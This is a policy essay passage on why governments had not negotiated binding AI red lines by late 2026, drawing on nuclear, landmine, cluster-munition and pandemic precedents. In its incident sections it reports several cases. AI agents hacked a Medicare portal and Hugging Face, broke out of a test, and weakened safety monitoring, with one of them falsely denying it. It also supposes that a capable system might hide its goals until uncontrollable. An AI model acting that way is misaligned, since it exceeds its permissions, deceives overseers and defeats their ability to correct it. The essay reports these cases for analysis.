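The Fukushima disaster in Japan exposed the weakness of that arrangement. An earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, The Japan Times (2015) reported. Hibbs (2015) notes in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* that Japan had assured the other parties only a year before the disaster that it had implemented the convention. Russia and Switzerland soon proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

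In December 2013, Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment that would have set safety targets for existing reactors as well as new ones. Most European governments supported it because their operators had been upgrading old reactors for years. The United States had taken a different approach and feared that many of its older plants would have to close. Companies that sold reactors also urged their governments to ensure the rules did not favour a competitor's design. Russia opposed the amendment too, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. In February 2015, the parties concluded that consensus was impossible and adopted a declaration instead (IAEA, 2015).

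The two accidents are closely comparable because they involved the same technology, the same agency and many of the same governments. The proposal after Chernobyl cost little and the groundwork for it already existed, whereas the one after Fukushima threatened expensive power stations, and its detailed version came 33 months after the accident. The cost probably mattered more than the delay, because the United States, China and India had refused compulsory standards soon after the disaster.

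### Covid-19 and blinding lasers

The scale of a disaster does not by itself determine how strong a treaty follows. Covid-19 killed millions of people, whereas Chernobyl killed about 30 in the first few months (estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands). Yet governments took more than five years to adopt the Pandemic Agreement, and they left its most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the medical products developed from them, to an annex for later negotiation. The United States had left the talks by the time the agreement was adopted.

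DeLeo and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was not a classic focusing event. It spread over months, experts had expected something like it, and it hit every country instead of one place. Congress and the press gave it much of their attention, but up to the autumn of 2020 the researchers found little sign of lessons that officials could apply to similar threats. Their data cover only the United States and end before the treaty talks began. Still, a slow harm with many causes gives governments more to argue about, and some of the likely harms from AI, such as mass manipulation, would resemble a pandemic more than a reactor explosion.

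Governments have also banned a weapon before it caused a disaster. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought together experts on eye injuries and military law. By 1995, the United States and China had both developed portable laser weapons that could damage eyes, but no army had used such weapons on a large scale. That September, the United States dropped its opposition to a ban, and in October governments adopted a protocol against using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The protocol is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum where the United States and Russia blocked a mandate on autonomous weapons in 2026.

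The ban on blinding lasers shows that a treaty doesn't require a disaster, even in a forum that works by consensus. But armies gave up very little. They kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and the protocol doesn't cover accidental blinding by these lasers. The ban took nine years from the first proposal. An AI ban agreed before a disaster would most likely cover something that governments and companies hardly want.

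### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian government did not learn of the hack until September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been affected.

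Few disputed that an AI system did this. But the harm was small, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese condemned the breach while calling its direct effects minor. He described it in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) also describes officials' anger over the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal hold-ups in Canberra, so the government was apparently responsible for some of the delay.

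The breach therefore fails Birkland's definition because the harm was too small and the news came out too slowly. If the news had come out within days, delegates would have heard it before the UN Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. They had no mandate to negotiate, so it might not have changed much, but Albanese could at least have raised it at a meeting on AI governance.

Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. ABC News reported two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are good evidence that developers do not fully control their agents, but people outside OpenAI learned of them from the company's own reports,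 which it published when it chose to.

Governments responded with national plans and voluntary promises. Australia began work on stricter AI rules, and the companies and governments behind the Paris Declaration in November promised better reporting of serious incidents. As with Chernobyl, those who knew about the accident did not warn the people it might affect. Chernobyl led to a binding duty to notify, and a similar duty would have been an obvious response this time, but governments did not create one.

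Part of the difference is that AI lacked a common system for reporting incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026) found that organisations define, classify and report AI incidents in different ways, which makes it hard to compare cases and learn from them. The IAEA, by contrast, had guidelines on which nuclear events to report a year before Chernobyl. The scale of the harm probably mattered more, because fallout over half of Europe frightened people far more than files from a statistics portal.

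### The school strike in Minab

The year's deadliest event involving AI was an American strike that hit a primary school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

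AI's role in the strike is much less clear than its role in the Medicare breach. Bloomberg reported that Maven, an American military system that uses AI to help choose targets, had recommended the site. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's investigation, also lists outdated data and old satellite images among the causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

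These accounts are compatible. A system can recommend striking a school because its data are old, and a person can approve the strike because checking every target would take too long. But people can blame whichever part of the process they like, as they do after school shootings in American politics. Those who want limits on military AI can point to Maven, and those who don't can point to the old data or the officer.

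The Pentagon began an investigation in March and had not published the results by late November. The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Without official findings, other governments had little to base a proposal on. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) shows that a debate about AI targeting had begun within a month. Eight months later, however, the United States still helped to block a negotiating mandate on autonomous weapons.

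The leading proposals might not have prevented the strike either. If a person approved the strike, Maven was not an autonomous weapon as most governments use the term, and the strike would not have broken the promise of human involvement in major military operations that Bessent described in November. A rule that covered the Minab strike would have to specify how recent the data must be and how long a person must spend on each target, and armies would resist both requirements.

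### The alarm over Mythos

Chinese officials worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and other American models, which they saw as potential offensive weapons, according to InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report from August. The officials also asked why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, points out that China was promoting open AI to the rest of the world at the time.

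Some reports linked this alarm to the opening of the US-China talks. The alarm may have made the talks more urgent, but Presidents Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to restart them, and the Bloomberg report does not say that Mythos was the reason. According to the report, China wanted a "mutually beneficial" approach at the talks and a friendly atmosphere for Xi's visit in September. The visit produced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but no limits on models like Mythos.

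Like the Cuban missile crisis, Mythos frightened a government before any disaster. But in 1962 both sides feared the same war, while in 2026 China feared a weapon in American hands and the American government mainly feared losing its lead. Trump told reporters in late July that he had to be careful in both directions, because too many restrictions could leave the United States behind China.

The Chinese government also saw American warnings about AI as part of the contest between the two countries. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown along with curbs on China's AI, the foreign ministry in Beijing objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that the ministry had already clashed with the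 company in August.

### Would a catastrophe help?

A disaster could change governments' minds about racing. In the model of two racing states, a government races if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 10%. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous, in which case a race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe, in which case the risk is 2%. Its overall estimate is

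0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%

so it races. Then a serious accident happens, of a kind that is five times as likely if AI is very dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the government should now put the chance that AI is very dangerous at about 56%, and its estimate of the risk rises to about 18%. It would now prefer joint restraint, although it would still need to be about 73% sure that its rival would hold back too.

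The result is different if the government blames the accident on its rival's carelessness. It then learns nothing about the danger of its own systems, its estimate stays at 7.6%, and it keeps racing. It may also trust its rival less. If even one government reacts this way, both race. Governments could well blame a rival for an AI accident, because a cyberattack by an agent that nobody controls could look just like a deliberate one. An agreed way to investigate incidents would help, but governments would need to set it up before the accident.

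A frightening event can lead to an arms race as well as restraint. After the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union signed the test ban, but it also expanded its long-range missile force until it matched that of the United States. A government that saw a rival's AI cause great damage might want to ban such systems or to have its own.

The more serious objection is that the worst disasters might leave nobody able to respond. Governments learn from accidents when small ones come before large ones. That order seems likely for cyberattacks, which vary greatly in size. It is less certain for loss of control, since a capable system that was hiding its goals would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. The cases OpenAI disclosed are somewhat reassuring, because those agents misbehaved early and people noticed. But those cases might also lead developers to train away only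 the misbehaviour they can see.

A catastrophe in early 2026 would probably have led to some international agreement by the end of the year. Governments moved that quickly after Chernobyl, and they could have agreed to a duty to report AI incidents or made a political commitment on the particular harm. Binding limits on frontier AI development would have been much less likely. They would have been costly, like the amendment proposed after Fukushima, and the Trump administration objected to global control of AI for reasons that an accident would not have removed. A very large disaster might have overcome those objections, but there is no good precedent for judging how large it would have had to be.

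Waiting for a catastrophe would be irresponsible. The IAEA already had voluntary guidelines before Chernobyl, and they are a large part of why the notification convention took only five months. Governments and researchers could prepare in the same way for AI by agreeing on which incidents to report, to whom and how fast. Australia would be a natural country to propose this, and the work could begin without American consent.

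## The absence of a group of states leading the negotiation

Australia or any other government could have proposed rules on AI without waiting for the United States. Medium-sized countries did this for landmines in 1996 and for cluster munitions in 2006, and both times they had a treaty within two years. They acted as champion states by convening the meetings, drafting the text and recruiting other governments, and they went ahead without the great powers. No group of states has done this for AI red lines, which could explain why nobody has started negotiating, even if American and Chinese companies would have ignored any resulting treaty.

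### How Canada and Norway left the consensus forum

Governments first dealt with landmines in the CCW, the forum that now handles autonomous weapons. In May 1996, its parties ended a review by adopting a protocol that still let armies use anti-personnel mines if they self-destructed after a set time or were laid in marked and guarded areas. About forty governments already wanted a full ban, but the CCW's consensus rule kept them from getting one.

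Canada invited these governments to Ottawa that October. Those that endorsed the aim of a ban took part fully, and the rest could only observe, so opponents could not weaken the plan. On the last day, the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked everyone to come back by December 1997 to sign a treaty that did not exist yet. He had warned hardly anyone, and some of Canada's allies were angry.

A core group that included Austria, Belgium, Norway and South Africa divided the work. Austria wrote the first draft, and several members hosted meetings. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-profit groups, attended the talks, and some governments included campaigners in their delegations. In the CCW, even campaigners' access isn't guaranteed. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening day of the November 2026 conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks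 as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The final landmine negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined late and asked for exceptions, including one for Korea. Under a consensus rule, it could have blocked the treaty until it got them. Instead, it found too little support and withdrew its proposals, and the other states adopted the text without a vote. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

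Norway repeated the method ten years later for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets that often fail to explode and later kill civilians. In November 2006, the parties to the CCW refused to negotiate a ban and offered only more discussion. The same day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced separate talks. Støre is now prime minister and one of the two leaders behind the 2026 call for control of frontier AI.

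To keep American allies in the treaty, negotiators let members take part in joint military operations with countries that still use cluster munitions. Campaigners disliked this clause, but without it some NATO members might not have signed. A treaty on military AI would probably need a similar clause for countries that share weapons and intelligence systems with the United States.

| Step | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons | Wider AI red lines |
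|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus forum falls short | May 1996 | Nov 2006 | Nov 2026 | No talks to fall short |
| Core group | Canada, Austria, Norway, South Africa and others | Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See | Seven states, working inside the forum | None |
| Invitation to separate treaty talks | Oct 1996 | Nov 2006 | None by early Dec 2026 | None |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote | Consensus | – |
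| Text adopted | Sept 1997 | May 2008 | – | – |

### The effect on countries that stayed out

Low use of landmines by members is weak evidence that the treaty works, because countries that needed mines were less likely to join. The behaviour of non-members is better evidence. More than fifty countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen did. Legal trade in them almost stopped. The United States never joined the treaty, but apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002, it did not use anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty changed what even non-members considered acceptable.

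Some of this restraint came before the treaty, though. The United States suspended exports of landmines in 1992, when the campaign had just begun. The treaty probably reinforced a change in US policy that was already under way.

The effect on cluster munitions was similar but smaller. Textron, the last American manufacturer, said in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing weak orders and the political climate. Several banks and pension funds had already refused to invest in producers.

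Both bans held up badly during the war in Ukraine. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines across the country since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, then withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty. So a treaty without the great powers can discourage them from using a weapon they hardly need, but it has much less influence once they think they need it. Governments that consider frontier AI essential to their power are unlikely to give it up just because other countries disapprove.

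### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, are the closest AI has come to this kind of process. By 2019, Secretary-General Guterres was calling such weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant" (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In 2023, he asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on them by 2026.

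That year the parties gave a group of experts the cautious task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair developed a draft over several sessions, and in September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later the experts agreed on a set of elements, after American and Russian delegates had deleted or weakened widely supported provisions.

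A core group of seven states then came forward. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) describes a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand had also belonged to the core group on cluster munitions. The proposal did not specify any prohibitions, so governments could support it before they agreed on what to ban.

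On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and another 15 in 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for the CCW to negotiate an instrument and nine abstained, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The five countries that voted against were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

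The number of supporters depends on what governments were asked to support. Campaigners told Newsweek that 130 countries wanted a binding instrument and about a dozen opposed one (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Fewer governments had agreed to anything more demanding. One of the counts below comes from *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a Guardian report.

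| Date | Governments | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2025 | 42 | Negotiating in the CCW on the basis of the draft | Automated Decision Research |
| 22 Oct 2026 | 50 | A strict negotiating mandate | Bot Mutiny |
| 29 Oct 2026 | 163 | A resolution asking the CCW to negotiate "an instrument" | Løvold |
| Nov 2026, mid-conference | 98 | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one | JURIST |
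| Nov 2026 | About 12 | A one-year deadline | Løvold |

Some of these figures come from campaigners' counts and others from statements that governments signed, so they are not strictly comparable. But the 163 votes clearly overstate how many governments would follow a core group out of the CCW.

*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the Geneva conference in a video message for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia had those words removed by the early hours of 21 November. The experts will now meet through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and governments will decide only at the end whether it should be binding.

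JURIST reports that the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The conference made a little progress, since the experts had previously worked on elements of an instrument and must now work on the instrument itself. Their work also has an end date, which Løvold had expected the United States and Russia to resist. But the two countries kept their veto and avoided any commitment to binding rules.

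### Why supporters stayed in the CCW

Supporters asked the CCW to open negotiations, with 163 countries voting in favor, although four of the five countries that voted no are parties to the CCW and can block negotiations there. Supporters could instead have tried to move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations.

One reason states have kept the negotiation in the CCW is that it includes the main military powers. Campaigners can judge a landmine ban by the injuries it prevents, even if Russia stays out. But a country that gives up autonomous weapons while its enemy keeps them may lose soldiers or territory. The war in Ukraine has made this worry more serious, and European governments that are buying drones may support a treaty only if it binds Russia. France and Germany were among the 50 states that asked for a strict mandate in October, but they wanted it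 within the CCW.

The new mandate also gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028. It isn't a sufficient reason, because CCW governments also offered to keep talking about cluster munitions in 2006, and Norway left anyway. But Norway had a better idea of who would follow, and it was willing to host and pay for a process.

Belgium had warned in October that a failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, which adopted its last protocol in 2003. Løvold concludes that governments serious about the problem must now negotiate elsewhere. They may still do so. By early December, only two weeks had passed since the Geneva conference, while Canada took five months to issue its invitation after the landmine talks disappointed it. But a new attempt would lack one prominent supporter, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

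Public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle. In an October poll for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported international control of AI weapons. But Britain did not join the 50 states that asked for a strict mandate.

### The leaders who called for limits in September 2026

Supporters of wider red lines had no forum to leave, though they had plenty of attention. The Center on International Cooperation recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Two months later, world leaders discussed AI throughout the opening week of the General Assembly.

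The leaders who spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly wanted quite different things. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called failing to address the regulation of AI and large technology companies "an unforgivable historical omission". Emmanuel Macron wanted governments to be able to audit models, but also said that France would take part in the race to build them. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that the benefits would be uneven. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, for stronger controls. None of them is reported to have invited other governments to negotiate a ban.

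As Macron's position shows, a government that hopes its own AI company will catch up has less reason to lead a campaign for prohibitions that could hold the company back. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and both companies signed the Paris Declaration in November. The landmine campaign did not have this difficulty, because Canada was not trying to build a world-leading landmine industry.

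The lists of signatories point to a possible core group. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments that signed the Paris Declaration on the first day. Five of them (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also backed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September. Canada and Norway know how to run a treaty process without the great powers, and the Netherlands is home to ASML.

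This group hardly overlaps with the governments leading on autonomous weapons. Of the seven governments that proposed negotiations in the CCW, only Ireland was among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call. The diplomats with the most recent experience drafting limits on AI were therefore mostly working on autonomous weapons instead.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has offered to lead in another way. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, and presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand*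 (2026).

Burnham had new reasons for concern. Hackers had attacked the work and pensions ministry the week before, and he said they appeared to have had help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that those methods would work on more powerful systems.

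The proposed agreement, which Burnham calls the Manchester Compact, would ask for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These are mostly duties and procedures, despite the talk of a line in the sand. "Humans must always retain control" is a principle, and it won't be a red line until somebody specifies which systems it rules out.

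Choosing the G20 limits what Britain can achieve. G20 leaders normally decide by consensus and issue statements without legal force, so the compact would be a political agreement at most, and the United States, China or Russia could weaken it. But any text the G20 agreed would cover the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. An honest broker needs to stay on good terms with all these governments, whereas Axworthy was prepared to annoy Canada's closest ally.

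Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Belgium, by contrast, banned landmines at home in 1995, before the Ottawa meeting. A domestic ban shows other governments that the proposer accepts the burdens, and gives negotiators a text to copy. Burnham could more easily ask for an international red line if British companies already had to respect it.

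### How far the landmine comparison goes

A country that stops laying mines and clears its fields protects its own people, whatever its neighbours do. Every new member of the Mine Ban Treaty therefore made the treaty more useful. Bans on some uses of AI work the same way. If thirty countries banned social scoring, their people would benefit even if China continued it.

The risk that people lose control of a frontier system is different, because the harm could spread to countries that had banned it. Suppose that seven American and Chinese companies each have a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe over some period, and that three companies elsewhere, with weaker models, each have a 0.2% chance. These figures are invented, and the chances are independent. The overall risk is

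1 − 0.98⁷ × 0.998³ ≈ 13.7%

If a treaty stopped the three weaker companies, the risk would fall only to 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13.2%. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the result depends on whoever takes the least care.

The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer precedent for frontier AI than the landmine ban, because in both cases a handful of countries have the technology and value it highly. Governments without nuclear weapons led the negotiations and adopted the text in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and they have kept modernising their arsenals. Some investors avoid companies that make nuclear weapons because of the treaty, but there is little sign that it has changed any government's plans.

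### What middle powers control

Countries without frontier developers have more influence over AI than most countries had over nuclear weapons, because American companies need customers and suppliers in those countries. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in Davos in January 2026 that middle powers must act together to avoid being dominated by larger ones, and he named AI as one area for cooperation.

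Some proposals would use this influence directly. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI systems, halt the most dangerous development and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amadori, Alfour and colleagues proposed a coalition that would restrict trade with countries that pursue superintelligence. The coalition would gain leverage as more countries joined.

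Market access is the easiest of these tools to use, because the EU already applies its AI bans to foreign firms. A company with 30% of its revenue in the coalition would probably accept a rule against self-replication that cost it 2%. It might leave rather than give up automated research, if it believed that such research would decide who wins. In 2024, Meta held back some of its models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, so governments that threaten to exclude a company must be prepared to do without its products. A company can also follow the rules for what it sells in Europe while training any model it wants in Texas.

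Governments could use control over chip-making equipment to limit AI training itself. The Dutch company ASML relies on German optics for its machines, Japan supplies essential materials and tools, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. If these governments stopped exports to countries that crossed a red line, they could slow the growth of computing power there within a few years, but they could not switch off the millions of chips already in use.

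The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would also risk serious retaliation if they restricted exports to the United States. All four rely on it for their defence, and Washington could cut off the supply of American parts for ASML's most advanced machines. The Netherlands has limited ASML's sales to China since 2019, but with American encouragement. Restricting sales to the United States would be much harder. Export controls are therefore a more realistic way to enforce an agreement that Washington supports than to force it to accept one.

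Middle powers can also make a prohibition seem legitimate. A text drafted by Kenya, Singapore and Norway would be harder to dismiss as an American attempt to hold China back, or as a Chinese attempt to catch up. The United States and China might later find it easier to join such a treaty than one drafted by their rival. France and China refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and joined it in 1992, although they joined as recognised nuclear powers.

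### What willing governments could have started

The Global Call's organisers had suggested that a group of willing states could launch treaty negotiations through a joint ministerial statement. Neither the United States nor China could have vetoed this. The cluster munitions process began with the support of 46 governments in February 2007. By November 2026, 32 governments had backed the Norwegian and Finnish call. If a few of them had prepared a short list of prohibitions and invited the others to a conference, they could have agreed on a negotiating mandate by the end of the year.

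If a group of states had led the effort, they would therefore probably have secured a mandate to negotiate. Their leadership would not have produced a treaty that covers most frontier AI, because the United States would have stayed out and China might have too.

Governments had understandable reasons not to take this route. Some still hoped that the United States would join a softer agreement, and many developing countries wanted access to AI at least as much as limits on it. The first large group of states did not come together on frontier AI until September 2026, a year after the Global Call, and it called for exploring an institution. A small group of states with a draft could have started recruiting others earlier, in New Delhi and Geneva.

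Such a group would do best to start with prohibitions that help even if only its members follow them, like bans on social scoring or on deploying AI agents that no operator can shut down. It could add rules on training later and make those binding only once the United States and China had ratified them. Members would then have a finished text if either government changed its mind.

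## Developing countries' priorities

Any group of states championing a binding agreement would need many members from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many governments there want computing power, skills and data before they discuss prohibitions, and some suspect that the leading AI powers would write rules to preserve their own lead. Countries in these regions hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly, so their priorities could explain why nobody used that majority to start negotiations on AI red lines.

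### Access first

At the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the Group of 77 and China (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for funding and lasting help to develop the infrastructure, skills and institutions that a country needs to build and regulate AI. The bloc did not mention red lines, but it supported human oversight and transparency and said that countries would need concrete help to put such principles into practice.

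In the transcript published as the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, sums up the country's position as "capacity before compliance", and Pakistan's technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, calls inclusion without investment "an empty promise".

Developing countries had the same priorities before the Global Call. They are clearest in the UN General Assembly's resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China proposed it and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Capital Ethiopia's *UN General Assembly unanimously adopts resolution to bridge global AI divide* (2024). The resolution leaves out military AI. It encourages richer countries to train people, share knowledge and transfer technology, but "on mutually agreed terms", so the owners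 of the technology can refuse. It also commits nobody to pay anything, so its promises of access are about as weak as the voluntary pledges on safety.

African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) the same month. Most of its fifteen areas for action concern using AI in fields such as farming, health and education, or building up the data, skills and investment to do so. In much less space, the strategy also covers the risks of autonomous weapons and asks the AU Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

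India set a similar agenda for the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The closing declaration has seven themes, only one of which is about security and trust, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times (India, Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Ninety countries endorsed it, but South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are not on the list. India's choice of themes left little room for the red lines that the Global Call's organisers had hoped for. The United States also endorsed the text and would have resisted prohibitions, so the declaration does not show whether India's or the United States' preferences mattered more.

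The Geneva meeting is better evidence. Guterres named red lines there as one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency, according to the sustainable development institute IISD. But the co-chairs' summary, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, does not include red lines among its four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

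### The gap in compute and investment

Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes, gave figures in Geneva that help to explain the emphasis on access. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Africa attracted 3% of global data-centre investment in 2024. In another speech, in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Bogantes said Latin America and the Caribbean had received 1% of global investment in AI.

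Africa has about 18% of the world's people, and Latin America and the Caribbean about 8%. Compared with the world average, investment per person was therefore about

3 / 18 ≈ 0.17 in Africa, and 1 / 8 ≈ 0.13 in Latin America and the Caribbean

or a sixth and an eighth. The two figures measure different kinds of investment, but both regions are clearly far behind.

Countries with little computing power have reason to worry about rules on who may have more. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy American AI chips almost freely, while capping sales to most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya. The Trump administration dropped it that May. A year later, the Group of 77 and China (2026) warned that measures that "restrict technology flows" could widen the gap. The South Centre, a policy institute founded by developing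 countries, insisted in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide alone how AI is governed.

These complaints are about export limits and who writes the rules. Because of them, developing countries would probably distrust a ban drafted in Washington or Beijing, but the Group of 77 did not object to bans in either statement. In its May statement, the bloc said that voluntary approaches alone were "insufficient to address systemic risks".

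### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The best-known precedent for this distrust is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

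The richer members kept part of the promise about peaceful technology. They have helped developing countries through the IAEA to treat cancer, improve crops and control insect pests, and a few countries, such as Mexico, bought power reactors. But in 1974 India, which had refused to join the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made using a Canadian reactor meant for peaceful research. The main exporters then agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment, and the restrictions also affected countries that had kept their promises. In 2008, the exporters made an exception for India, which critics saw as rewarding a country for staying out of the treaty.

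Disarmament has gone more slowly than most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty expected. The world has over 80% fewer nuclear warheads than at the peak in 1986, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have them. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995, so those without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let it lapse. Their frustration is a large part of why so many of them supported the nuclear ban treaty in 2017.

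Those members also gained security, because their neighbours don't have nuclear weapons either. That is a good reason to join even an unequal treaty. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, whereas nine have them today.

An AI red line would repeat the nuclear bargain only if it kept countries that are behind in AI from catching up. A cap on training compute could do that, but a ban on AI systems copying themselves without authorisation would not.

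The cost of proving compliance could still favour large companies. If the necessary tests cost $2 million, they would take up 0.2% of the budget for a $1 billion model but 40% of the budget for a $5 million one. Negotiators could avoid much of this imbalance by agreeing to exempt small models or pay for their tests.

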